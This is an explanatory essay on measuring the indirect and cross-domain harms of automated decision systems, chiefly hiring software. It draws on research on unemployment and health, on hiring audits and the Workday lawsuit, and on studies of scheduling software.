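# Counting indirect and cross-domain harms when evaluating deployed AI systems

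## What an indirect, cross-domain harm is

An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes decisions about people. Some apply rules written by officials or programmers, and others learn patterns from past records. Employers, banks, landlords and welfare offices use both kinds. Most researchers who study these systems examine whether the decisions are accurate and whether they treat different groups alike. But decisions also have later effects, some of them in parts of life that the system has nothing to do with.

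Suppose a bookkeeper who has lost her job applies to a firm that screens applications with software. The software gives her application a low score and no recruiter reads it. She finds work after nine months, but would have found it after three if the firm had interviewed her. During the extra six months she lives on benefits and savings, falls behind on the rent, sleeps badly and stops collecting her blood pressure tablets. By the end of the year her doctor is treating her for depression, and her blood pressure is much higher than before.

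Employment, housing, household finances and health are each a *domain*, an area of life with its own institutions and measures. The *direct harm* here is the lost chance of an interview, along with any distress the rejection itself caused. The rest is *indirect harm*, because it reached her through at least one further event after the software's output. The extra months without work are indirect but still belong to employment, the domain in which the firm used the software. The depression is a *cross-domain harm* because it is indirect and falls in a different domain. The low score led to longer unemployment, then lower income, then worse health. This sequence is a *causal chain*, and a researcher can test each step separately. The chain starts with the *developer*, the company that built the software, and the *deployer*, the company that used it on applicants, though neither would normally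 learn about her blood pressure.

Real cases are harder to classify. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, sorted harms into nine types and warned that direct and indirect impacts are difficult to tell apart. Their scheme lets an annotator record several harms for one incident, which is better than one label per case, but a list containing financial loss and ill health doesn't show whether the loss led to the ill health. The scheme also counts a harm as "actual" only where published reports say it happened. This can miss later harms, because few reporters follow a rejected applicant for a year.

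In *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 papers and frameworks. They classify hiring discrimination as an "allocative" harm, in which a system withholds resources or opportunities, and damage to health as an "interpersonal" harm. One of their examples of damage to health is testimony from a borrower whose loan app messaged friends and relatives about an unpaid loan. The borrower lost friends, eventually lost a job, and at one point attempted suicide. The case involves debt, friendship, work and health, but they list it under only one category. They also warn that harms overlap and that their categories should not be used to separate them.

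### Cumulative harm, feedback loops and systemic risk

In a causal chain, one effect leads to another of a different kind, whereas cumulative harm comes from many small effects adding up. *HALF* (2025), a method for testing the fairness of language models, gives the example of biased recommendations, which gradually disadvantage people by filtering what they see. Similarly, a job applicant might get low scores from two hundred employers. Each score does her little harm because any single application was unlikely to succeed, so an assessor who examined one employer at a time would find almost nothing.

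A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs change its later inputs. If screening software marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, each rejection lengthens the gap that the next screening will detect. Shelby and colleagues found that researchers had described such loops between pricing algorithms and existing inequalities of income and education.

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, as in the "flash crashes" that can follow when automated finance fails at scale. The closest equivalent in hiring would be an industry where most firms buy from one vendor, so that a single fault shuts the same people out of all of those firms.

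The bookkeeper's case could involve all of these at once, but they are worth separating because they require different data. To trace a chain, a researcher has to follow individuals across domains for months or years. Detecting cumulative harm requires pooling records from many deployers, and detecting a feedback loop requires tracking how the system's inputs change over time.

### Compared with what

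Saying that the software harmed the bookkeeper means that she would have been better off under some alternative, and an evaluator has to specify which one. This alternative, the *counterfactual*, is what would have happened to the same people without the system, or with whatever would have replaced it. Igelström, Kopasker and colleagues (2024) pose the test as the question "the effect of what, compared to what?" in *Estimating the causal effects of income on health*.

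The story above compares the rejection with getting an interview, which is a reasonable way to ask what the rejection did to her. To judge the software, we should compare it with what the firm would have done otherwise, which is have a recruiter skim the pile. The recruiter might have turned her down too. When two hundred people apply for one post, at least 199 will be rejected under any method. The software changes which people are rejected, but it adds to the total harm only if it leaves posts unfilled, steers rejections towards people who will suffer more from them, or keeps rejecting the same people at one firm after another.

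The *total effect* is the average difference in outcome between the two scenarios, by all routes together. Let Y(1) be a person's score on a scale of distress one year after the software rejects the application, and Y(0) the score the same person would have had if the software had passed it on. Then, with E standing for the average over all applicants concerned:

Total effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Nobody can observe both scores for one person, so an estimate always depends on a comparison with other people or with the same people at another time.

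A researcher can split the total effect by choosing an intermediate step. Take income, and write M(1) and M(0) for the income a person would have with and without the rejection. Y now depends on the rejection and on income:

E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The first term on the right is the effect of rejection through income. It compares rejected people with themselves, changing only their income. The second term is the rest of the effect, with income held where it would have been without the rejection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distress averages 30 after a rejection and would have averaged 24 without one, so the total effect is 6 points. If someone had topped up the rejected applicants' incomes to what they would otherwise have earned, distress would have averaged 28. The effect through income is then 2 points, and the remaining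 4 points arise in other ways.

Statisticians call the 2 points the "indirect effect" and the 4 points the "direct effect", but their indirect effect covers only what passes through the measured step, in this case income. The 4 points include the distress of being rejected, which is a direct harm, and the loss of routine and company during the extra months without work, which is an indirect harm because unemployment causes it. A small "indirect effect" through income therefore does not show that indirect harm is small.

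Estimating the split also requires more from the data than estimating the total effect. If a firm chose at random which borderline applicants to reject, comparing the rejected and accepted groups would give a fairly clean estimate of the total effect. It would not give the split, because income was not randomly assigned. An undiagnosed illness might cause an applicant both to earn less and to feel worse a year later, and a careless analysis would attribute feeling worse to the lower income.

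The answer also depends on how long evaluators wait before measuring harm. Igelström and colleagues note that suicides have responded quickly to changes in economic circumstances, while cancer deaths may take years or decades to respond, so a one-year study and a ten-year study of the same event can reach different results and both be correct. The answer depends too on *attribution*, which means deciding how much of a harm is due to the system and how much to other causes. The bookkeeper's original job loss and her existing blood pressure also contributed to how she ended the year. When removing any one of several causes would have prevented the harm, their shares need not add up to 100 percent.

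### Social position and health

The last step in the bookkeeper's chain, from work and income to health, has a large literature. *Social determinants of health* (2025), a fact sheet from the World Health Organization (WHO), defines the term as "the conditions in which people are born, grow, work, live and age", together with the wider forces, such as economic policy and social norms, that shape those conditions. WHO claims that these determinants influence health more than either genes or access to health care. Its *World report on social determinants of health equity, 2025* (2025) adds that they also outweigh personal choices.

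*Social justice, epidemiology and health inequalities* (Marmot, 2017) describes a *social gradient* in which health worsens step by step down the social scale, so that people in the middle have worse health than people at the top. If everyone in England aged 30 and over had the death rate of university graduates, 202,000 fewer of them would die each year. Marmot's Whitehall studies of British civil servants found a gradient by grade of employment, and low control at work explained part of it. He uses the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's phrase "the causes of the causes" for whatever makes direct causes of illness, such as smoking, more common lower down the scale.

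If these claims hold, they offer a way to estimate harms that nobody has measured directly. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, argue that policymakers should use this research when they weigh the risks of AI against its benefits. However, the gradient is only an association, and *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks* sets out the possible explanations. Social position may affect health (social causation), health may affect social position (health selection), or something else, such as genetic endowment or cognitive ability, may affect both.

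Case and Paxson (2010), in *The Long Reach of Childhood Health and Circumstance*, reanalyzed data from the second Whitehall study, which began in 1985 with 10,308 civil servants. A lower civil service grade was associated with poorer self-rated health in later years, but the association disappeared once they accounted for the grades people went on to hold. When they looked at changes within each person's career, they found robust evidence that self-rated health affected later grade, but no evidence of the reverse.

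Experiments with money also support the sceptics' view. *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2016) used Swedish lottery prizes, which are randomly assigned, and ruled out an effect of wealth on ten-year mortality even one sixth as large as the ordinary association between the two. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied a US trial that gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. Stress and food security improved considerably, but only briefly. Self-reported physical health and clinical biomarkers did not improve, nor did mental health after the first year.

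Marmot concedes to the economists that illness can stop a person working, and admits he overstated things when he said all the evidence pointed to causation running from social conditions to health. He does not accept that selection could explain the gradient across English neighbourhoods, since people would have to choose where to live according to their health with remarkable precision. And if bad air and crowded housing made Victorian mill workers ill, he sees no reason to start by assuming that living and working conditions no longer make people ill.

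The study of monks gives him some support. Men from rich and poor backgrounds live on much the same terms inside a monastery, and the study found no gradient in their mortality. This is what one would expect if unequal resources produce the gradient elsewhere, though men who enter monasteries may be unusual in other ways. *Health and health behaviours in adolescence as predictors of education*, a Finnish study, found that teenagers' health and habits modestly predicted their education and occupation as adults, and concluded that selection and causation operate together.

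None of this refutes the bookkeeper's chain. She lost money, whereas the lottery winners and the people in the American trial gained it, and Igelström and colleagues cite evidence that losses of income damage health more than gains improve it. In the 2015 working-paper version of the lottery study, Cesarini and colleagues confine their conclusion to affluent countries with extensive safety nets. Everyone in the Whitehall study had a job when it began, so the study is poorly suited to measuring the effects of unemployment.

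Lost income may not be the main way unemployment affects mental health. *Which is most important for mental health*, an analysis of a long-running survey of British households, found no strong evidence that a change in income by itself alters mental health. Similar studies that adjusted for employment status had also found little or no effect. Studies that follow people after they lose their jobs test the chain more directly than any of these.

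Because of this dispute, an assessor cannot estimate the deaths caused by software by multiplying the gradient by the income that rejected applicants lost. If the Swedish results applied to these applicants, that estimate would be more than six times the true number.

An argument made link by link can also fail even when each link holds on average. Marmot has evidence that poverty affects early development, that early development predicts schooling, and that schooling is associated with adult health, but he has no randomised trial showing that less child poverty today means smaller health inequalities sixty years from now. Anyone assessing hiring software will have to argue in the same way. But rejection might lengthen unemployment mainly for older applicants, while unemployment damages health mainly among younger ones. Both links would then hold on average, but rejection would damage hardly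 anyone's health by lengthening their unemployment.

### Corrosive disadvantage

In *Disadvantage*, a work of political philosophy, Wolff and De-Shalit (2007) offer terms for harms that lead to other harms. Jonathan Wolff explained them to Sandrine Berges in *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (2006), shortly before the book came out. A *corrosive disadvantage* leads to further disadvantages. Its opposite, a *fertile functioning*, is something a person manages to do or be that helps with other things. Wolff leaves it to social scientists to find out which disadvantages are corrosive. Unemployment is an obvious candidate, and the argument over the Whitehall data is in effect about whether low rank damages health or is only correlated with bad health. Wolff also observes that people who do badly in one respect typically do badly in several, but this clustering could occur whether or not one disadvantage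 causes another.

One of Wolff's examples is British slum clearance in the 1960s and 1970s. Councils moved people out of very poor housing into tower blocks with better heating, sanitation and kitchens. The move also broke up communities, and loneliness, alcohol and drug dependence and ill health followed. A housing department that kept only housing statistics would have recorded a success. Wolff calls this "tunnel vision" and thinks it is often avoidable, since another way to reach the same goal may have better side effects.

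He adds that it may be impossible to say whether such tenants ended up better or worse off overall, because well-being has several parts and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. The same problem arises in adding the bookkeeper's lost wages to her depression. Wolff and de-Shalit address it by trying many different weightings and checking whether the ranking of people changes. The ranking will hardly change where the same people do badly in every respect. The same test would work on two hiring systems if one of them did more damage in every domain. If one caused applicants to lose more income and the other caused more illness, the choice of weights would determine which system counted as more harmful.

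Wolff also counts exposure to risk as a disadvantage in its own right. People on temporary contracts are worse off than permanent staff on the same pay, even if they never become unemployed, because they worry about losing their jobs and find it harder to plan. So the risk of a later step in a causal chain can harm people even if that step never happens.

### Three things people call evaluation

People who work on AI use the word "evaluation" for at least three activities. A *model evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, usually on prepared tasks and apart from any particular use. Developers of the most capable models publish these results in a *system card*, a report released with the model. An audit of a deployed system checks whom the software passes and rejects when an employer or agency uses it, whether its errors fall more heavily on some groups, and whether staff follow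 its scores. An *impact assessment* examines how the system's use will affect people or has affected them. Assessors usually do this before deployment.

Good results in one domain do not carry over to the next. A model may give identical CVs the same score whatever name is at the top, and the employer may still set the cut-off so high that nobody with a gap in employment gets through. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) explains the general reason, which is that a prediction someone uses is itself an intervention, because it changes decisions, which change outcomes. The paper concludes that evaluators have to measure a system's full effects in a specific context, including how it affects an institution's faithfulness to its own procedures.

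"Full effects" ought to include the bookkeeper's depression, but all three activities usually cover only one domain. *HALF* goes further than most model tests by weighting a model's biases by how serious the consequences would be in each use. For medicine it considers delays to life-saving treatment, and for hiring it considers economic inequality but not illness. Asking people to foresee harms does not necessarily help. *ECHO* (2025) had participants match types of bias with the harms they would expect. They mostly named damage to health when the system diagnosed disease and lost opportunities when it screened job applicants.

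A more practical obstacle is that auditors work from the employer's records, which end when the applicant leaves the hiring process. The tax authority has her later earnings and her doctor has her diagnosis, but nobody routinely links those records to the employer's.

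## Hiring software and the health of people kept out of work

A hiring audit compares how often a firm's software passes applicants from different groups. The share of a group's applicants who pass is its *selection rate*. Dividing that by the highest rate of any group gives the *impact ratio*. Under the *four-fifths rule*, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. If software passes 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, and investigators may ask the employer to justify its method.

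The gap also has to be larger than chance would explain. Auditors check this by dividing the difference between the two rates by its standard error and looking for a result of at least 1.96 in either direction. Rates of 60 and 45 percent give 2.1 with 100 applicants in each group, which meets the threshold, but only 1.3 with 40 in each group.

The result depends heavily on which applications the auditor groups together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play short online games, and a model for each job compares their play with that of at least 50 people already doing it. Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test comfortably.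 When each job was tested separately, 10.6 percent of positions failed for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Pooling hides this because a job that favours one group can offset a job that favours another.

If the failing positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful one, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have been recommended. An assessor interested in health could start from those numbers, but they measure recommendations, and most recommended applicants don't get the job either.

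New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios. City guidance lets a vendor supply pooled records from several employers, so an audit can miss what Bommasani and colleagues found. Employers also have discretion to decide whether the law applies to them. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports a maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day and notes that the state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025.

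The rule is based on *disparate impact*, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it hurts one group more than others, whatever the employer intended. Applicants can still sue, but according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement.

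Language models, which can read CVs directly, raise the same questions, and the evidence on them is mixed. An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had several models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men than to otherwise similar candidates, enough to change hiring chances by one to three percentage points. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added realistic details such as a company description and an instruction to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent, in favour of Black and female candidates. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so neither result shows an employer much about a current tool. Together they suggest that the direction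 of bias can change with the prompt, and that an audit should use the employer's own prompt.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software has so far produced little evidence on whether the software causes rejections. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the vendor Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and got none, and that some rejections came within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

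In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In March 2026 she ruled that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law, HR Dive (2026) reported. She later let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. In September the plaintiffs asked to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the group pursuing the age claim. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

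Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's two filings. Workday says that its customers decide whom to reject, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence its AI features scored them. It also says applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

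This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications end in rejection or silence with or without AI. In testimony the plaintiffs cite, a Workday witness said its recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or about 13 applications per offer. Detecting an effect would require comparing rejection rates for similar applicants at employers that use the AI and employers that do not. Workday has a better point about the plaintiffs' expert. The company says the expert did not analyze age, because the records contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. If so, nobody in the case has yet tested whether the software causes rejections in the age group, which is the first step in the causal chain.

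The plaintiffs also allege that Workday's tools use career interruptions, medical leave and patterns typical of treatment and recovery, all of which are common among people with conditions such as cancer and asthma. The judge had dismissed an earlier version of this claim because it didn't explain how the tools disadvantaged disabled people. The allegation remains unproven, but if it is true, illness can lead to rejection. Whether rejection then leads to more illness depends on how being out of work affects people's health.

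### What losing a job does to health

*Losing Life and Livelihood*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Roelfs and colleagues, pooled 42 studies and found a death rate 63 percent higher among unemployed people than among others, after adjusting for age and other differences. That is a *relative risk* of 1.63, meaning the rate in one group divided by the rate in a comparable group. *Inequalities in US Life Expectancy by Area Unemployment Level, 1990–2010* cites a comparison that put the relative risk at 2.4 in the United States and 1.4 in Germany.

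Health selection can inflate estimates of how much unemployment harms health, because illness also causes job loss. Adjusting for illness helps only when it has been recorded.

Economists therefore study plant closures and mass layoffs. When a plant shuts, everyone loses their job, for reasons unrelated to any one worker's health. Researchers can then compare those workers with similar people whose employers stayed open.

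Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the earnings records of men in Pennsylvania to federal death records running to 2006. The study covered men who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, and counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 while the firm's workforce was at least 30 percent below its peak. Death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after displacement, and still 10 to 15 percent higher twenty years later. If that later increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Men who lost their jobs near retirement age showed little effect.

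Firms might have laid off their least healthy workers, so Sullivan and von Wachter reanalyzed the data by firm, pooling the men who left with those who stayed so that the choice of whom to lay off could not affect the result. Deaths still rose among men from the shrinking firms. They concede that the recession in Pennsylvania was severe and that their figures may overstate the average effect of losing a job.

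Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2015), in *Job Loss, Firm-Level Heterogeneity and Mortality*, ran a similar study of sudden firm closures in the Netherlands and reviewed the Nordic research. Eliason and Storrie (2009) studied Swedish closures, and Browning and Heinesen (2012) studied Danish ones.

| Study | People who lost jobs | Rise in risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and von Wachter | Long-serving men in Pennsylvania, 1980–86 | 50–100% in the first year, 10–15% after 20 years |
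| Eliason and Storrie | Swedish workers aged 25–64, 1987–88 | 44% over four years for men, no effect found for women |
| Browning and Heinesen | Danish men aged 20–60 in steady work | 84% in the first year, 36% over four years, 10% over twenty |
| Bloemen and colleagues | Dutch men aged 45–59 in steady work, 2003–05 | 34% over five years |

The percentages look large partly because few men of working age die in any given year. The Dutch rise of 34 percent amounts to six additional deaths for every 1,000 men over five years.

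Evidence from closures can also mislead, because failing firms may have employed less healthy people to begin with, or their healthier staff may have left early. Bloemen and colleagues' estimate fell from 46 percent to 34 percent when they included measures of the workforce's earlier health and other characteristics. They believe they were the first to make this adjustment, which suggests that the Swedish and Danish figures are somewhat too high.

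The causes of death also differ from study to study. In Sweden the increase came from suicide and alcohol. The Danish study found more deaths from suicide and from heart and circulatory disease, and the Dutch one found more from strokes and smoking-related cancers. The increase in cancer deaths within five years is odd, since smoking usually takes much longer to kill. Some of those men were probably ill, or heavy smokers, before their firms closed, and the study's adjustments may not have fully accounted for this.

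By contrast, Martikainen, Mäki and Jäntti saw no rise in deaths after job loss in Finland. Salm found no effect of plant closures on self-reported physical or mental health in an American survey of older people. Michaud, Crimmins and Hurd, using the same survey, found higher mortality after layoffs but not after closures. We would expect this pattern if employers tend to lay off people who are already unwell, but the study's sample was small.

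Picchio and Ubaldi (2022), in *Unemployment and Health*, collected 327 results from 65 articles. Unemployment was associated with significantly worse health in 189 results, 136 showed no significant effect, and 2 showed an improvement. The average effect was small and mostly psychological, and it was closer to zero in studies that addressed reverse causation. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive findings in two of the main research designs meant to establish cause. Of two studies they discuss on partners of unemployed people, one found that the partners' mental health suffered almost as much as that of the unemployed people themselves, and the other found no effect.

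*Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment* pooled 38 studies that followed people over time. Unemployed people had worse mental health symptoms by 0.19 standard deviations, a small difference, and symptoms eased by a similar amount when people found work. The paper rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

An assessor should use a range, because a single number would imply too much confidence in this evidence. Losing a long-held job probably raises the risk of death for middle-aged men, at least for a few years. There is much less evidence for women, and a relative risk of 1.63 is too high to use as a causal estimate for unemployment in general.

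### From losing a job to not getting one

All of these studies begin with someone losing a job, whereas hiring software stops people from getting one. The bookkeeper was laid off before any software processed her application, so any shock from the layoff, including the sharp early rise in deaths that Sullivan and von Wachter found, resulted from her old employer's decision. Only the effects of the six extra months she spent out of work can be attributed to the software.

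Those months may also do less damage than the job loss itself. The Pennsylvanian men lost 15 to 20 percent of their long-run earnings, and those who lost more tended to have larger increases in mortality. The men had held well-paid jobs for years and could not find others as good. An applicant who misses one opening may soon find a similar job, and some applicants already have a job and stay in it.

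Most rejections by hiring software make no difference to whether someone works. Suppose, for illustration, that recruiters hire one in twenty of the applicants the software passes. If the software wrongly rejects 1,000 people, about 50 of them miss a job they would otherwise have had. The health effects of unemployment should be counted only for those 50, and only for as long as the rejection keeps each of them out of work. Counting them for all 1,000 would overstate the harm at least twentyfold.

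Bommasani and colleagues cite research on the harm of long unemployment as a reason to worry about repeated rejection, but their records end with the software's recommendation. A direct test would compare the later employment and medical records of applicants who scored just above and just below a cut-off, since the two groups should be nearly identical.

### Who gets the job instead

Someone else usually gets the job that the bookkeeper misses. If that person was also unemployed, their health may improve about as much as hers suffers. Counting illness only among rejected applicants would then record a harm that no change to the software could remove.

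Critics of *algorithmic monoculture*, where many employers use the same or similar software, fear that an applicant whom one firm rejects will then fail everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up jobless however firms choose. For example, if two firms each hire one of three candidates, one person is left out whether the firms use the same ranking or different ones. With a shared ranking, the second firm hires the runner-up, and the candidate ranked third is left out. If rankings are drawn at random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out in either case.

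The number of jobless people can stay the same while the harm changes, because unemployment hurts some people more than others. Let h be the harm a person suffers from staying out of work. If software causes a firm to hire Ben instead of Ana, the total changes by:

Change in total harm = h(Ana) − h(Ben)

The total is higher if Ana has more to lose, as people with little education or no unemployment benefits might. In the German and American comparison, unemployed Americans in those groups had the worst health. These are associations, with the problems already described, but someone without savings or benefits plausibly suffers more from another month without pay. Software that marks down career gaps may well reject such people more often.

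Shared software could also raise total harm by concentrating unemployment on the same people, if later months out of work do more damage than earlier ones because savings run out or people give up looking. If every month does equal damage, one person out of work for a year suffers as much as two people out for six months each, combined. The evidence conflicts. Picchio and Ubaldi found that short and long spells affect health equally, but they also cite a review by Milner and colleagues that linked longer unemployment to higher odds of suicide.

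Of the people in the pymetrics data who applied to four positions, the software recommended 10 percent for none of them. Of those who applied to ten, it recommended 4 percent for none. If every position independently turned down 41.8 percent of applicants, the average rate in the data, only about 3 percent would fail at all four and about 1 in 6,000 at all ten. Bommasani and colleagues made the comparison using each position's own rejection rate and still found more repeated failure than chance would produce. This is partly because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days and some employers share a model.

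They then ran 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But applicants who kept to jobs related to those they had applied for would need to apply for 25 positions to bring their chance of failing all of them below 0.1 percent. If the models' decisions were independent, 10 would be enough.

The shared vendor's contribution to this is harder to measure. Separate human recruiters would also reject weaker applicants more often than chance predicts. Bommasani and colleagues respond by citing an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American firms, where repeated rejection was close to the rate expected if the firms decided independently. But the CVs were deliberately similar in quality, so the experiment could not show how often human recruiters agree about real differences. A fairer test would compare the same applicants at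 employers with different vendors.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument assumes that firms fill all their posts, but they acknowledge that firms using the same ranking might chase the same candidates and fail to hire. An unfilled post leaves one more person out of work without benefiting anyone else. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a mathematical limit on the loss of welfare in this kind of hiring market and concludes that the danger to overall welfare does not seem grave. A model of the hiring market cannot show what happens to health, but it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims that shared software makes a population sicker.

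A shared vendor helps evaluators in one way because it has records of the same person's applications to many employers. Bommasani and colleagues could measure repeated rejection only because pymetrics held those records.

### Equal treatment of unequal records

Hiring software can reject disadvantaged people more often even when it treats applicants with the same record alike. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) divide total discrimination into direct and systemic discrimination. *Direct discrimination* occurs when a decision-maker treats two people with the same record differently because of their group. *Systemic discrimination* occurs when equally qualified people have different records because of how others treated them earlier or elsewhere.

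Suppose two groups of bookkeepers are equally good at the work. In group A, 10 percent have a gap in their employment history, and in group B, 40 percent do, because worse housing and health care have made more of them ill. The software ignores group membership. It passes 60 percent of applicants without a gap and 20 percent of those with one:

Group A: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

Group B: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%

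Direct discrimination is zero, and the whole 12-point difference is systemic. Changing the name at the top of a CV, as researchers do when they test language models, would not reveal it. The four-fifths rule would flag the software, because 44 divided by 56 is 0.79, but the auditor would not learn from this that the difference began in housing and health care. If 35 percent of group B had gaps, the ratio would be 0.82 and the software would pass.

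Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that fairness research usually misses structural injustice because it sorts people by race or sex and leaves out where they live. Standard datasets often omit addresses. Tang and colleagues want auditors to measure conditions such as school funding or access to health care, which vary within racial groups as well as between them. Using a model of college admissions, they also argue that correcting for race alone can create new unfairness between people from richer and poorer areas.

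In the bookkeepers' case, the employer did not cause the gaps. Whether it has a duty not to compound earlier injustice is a separate question. If its recruiters already applied the same gap rule, the software adds no harm, although dropping the rule might still prevent harm.

Measuring systemic discrimination requires knowing when people with different records are equally qualified. Job performance is the obvious measure, but an employer observes it only for the people it hires. It could learn more by interviewing a random sample of the applicants its software rejects and hiring the good ones. This would also show how many capable people the gap rule had been keeping out.

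## Scheduling software and Indiana's benefits system: knock-on effects that were measured

To find out whether hiring software damages health, a researcher would have to follow applicants long after the employer's records end. Researchers have done something similar for shift scheduling and welfare benefits. In each case, a new rule or system reached only some workplaces or counties, so researchers could compare similar people who were and weren't affected.

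### How unpredictable shifts reach family life

Many large shops and restaurants plan their staffing with software that estimates customer numbers and sales. *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* (Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, 2021) describes how employers use it to keep as few people on shift as demand allows. These employers guarantee workers few regular hours, add shifts at the last minute and ask people to go home early. Some also use *on-call shifts*, for which workers keep the day free and learn a few hours beforehand whether to come in.

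*How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (2026), a review by the Shift Project, a research group that surveys service workers, reports that 59 percent of these workers regularly get less than two weeks' notice of their schedules and 26 percent had worked an on-call shift in the past month. The review also covers cancelled shifts, changed hours and "clopenings", in which someone closes the shop at night and opens it the next morning. Nearly nine in ten workers had experienced at least one of these five practices.

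Unpredictable schedules could affect life outside work in several ways. Closing one night and opening the next morning cuts into sleep, and waiting to hear about a shift may keep people awake. A cancelled shift means lost pay. Parents find it harder to use formal childcare when they don't know their hours, and a late change can force them to miss things that matter to their children.

Workers with unstable schedules report more distress, worse sleep and more stress as parents, but they also tend to have low pay and little job security, which could explain all three. *The Effects of the Emeryville Fair Workweek Ordinance on the Daily Lives* (Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitz-Henley, 2022) cites research that compared the same parents on different days and found that their mood and sleep were worse on days when their schedules changed unexpectedly. This comparison rules out lasting differences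 between families, such as income or temperament, as the cause, though a child's illness could both keep a parent awake and disrupt a shift.

### An experiment in Gap stores

Williams, Lambert and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with the clothing retailer Gap from November 2015 to August 2016 (*Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report*, 2019). They assigned 19 of 28 stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas to practices meant to make schedules steadier, and compared them with the other nine.

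Workers in the first group rated their sleep 6 to 8 percent better on average as a result. The evidence on stress, money worries and physical symptoms such as headaches was mixed, and the study found few other average effects on health or well-being.

Williams and colleagues suggest that the health effects were small because the practices made schedules only modestly more stable. After an early stage of the study, Gap also ended on-call shifts and gave more notice of schedules throughout the company. Workers welcomed both changes, but the experiment could not measure their effects because the comparison stores had them too. The sample was also small, at 28 stores. Workers in the same store share a manager and a rota, so surveying more of them adds less information than adding another store would.

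In the survey taken before the experiment, workers reported sleeping an average of 6.2 hours on nights they worked, and 47 percent said their schedule interfered with their sleep. Among parents, 56 percent of fathers and 39 percent of mothers had cancelled something important to their child in the previous three months because of their Gap schedule. About half of all workers reported at least moderate food insecurity, and 19 percent had put off seeing a doctor or filling a prescription because they lacked money. These last two figures show how poor many retail workers are, but they don't measure how much of that poverty comes from scheduling.

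### Laws in Seattle and Emeryville

Seattle's Secure Scheduling ordinance, which took effect in 2017, requires large retail and food employers to give two weeks' notice of schedules and to pay extra for late changes and for shifts too close together. Harknett and colleagues recruited workers at covered companies through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. They surveyed 754 workers in Seattle before the law took effect and 441 in its second year, along with several thousand workers at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas.

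Last-minute schedule changes without extra pay became less common by 19 percentage points in Seattle and by 6 points elsewhere, so Harknett and colleagues attribute a drop of 13 points to the law. They calculated the other effects the same way. By the second year, the law had raised the share of workers with two weeks' notice by 11 points, the share who slept well by 11 points (from about 30 percent), and the share who described themselves as happy by 7 points. It had lowered the share with at least one material hardship, such as hunger or trouble paying bills, by 10 points. It had no significant effect on psychological distress.

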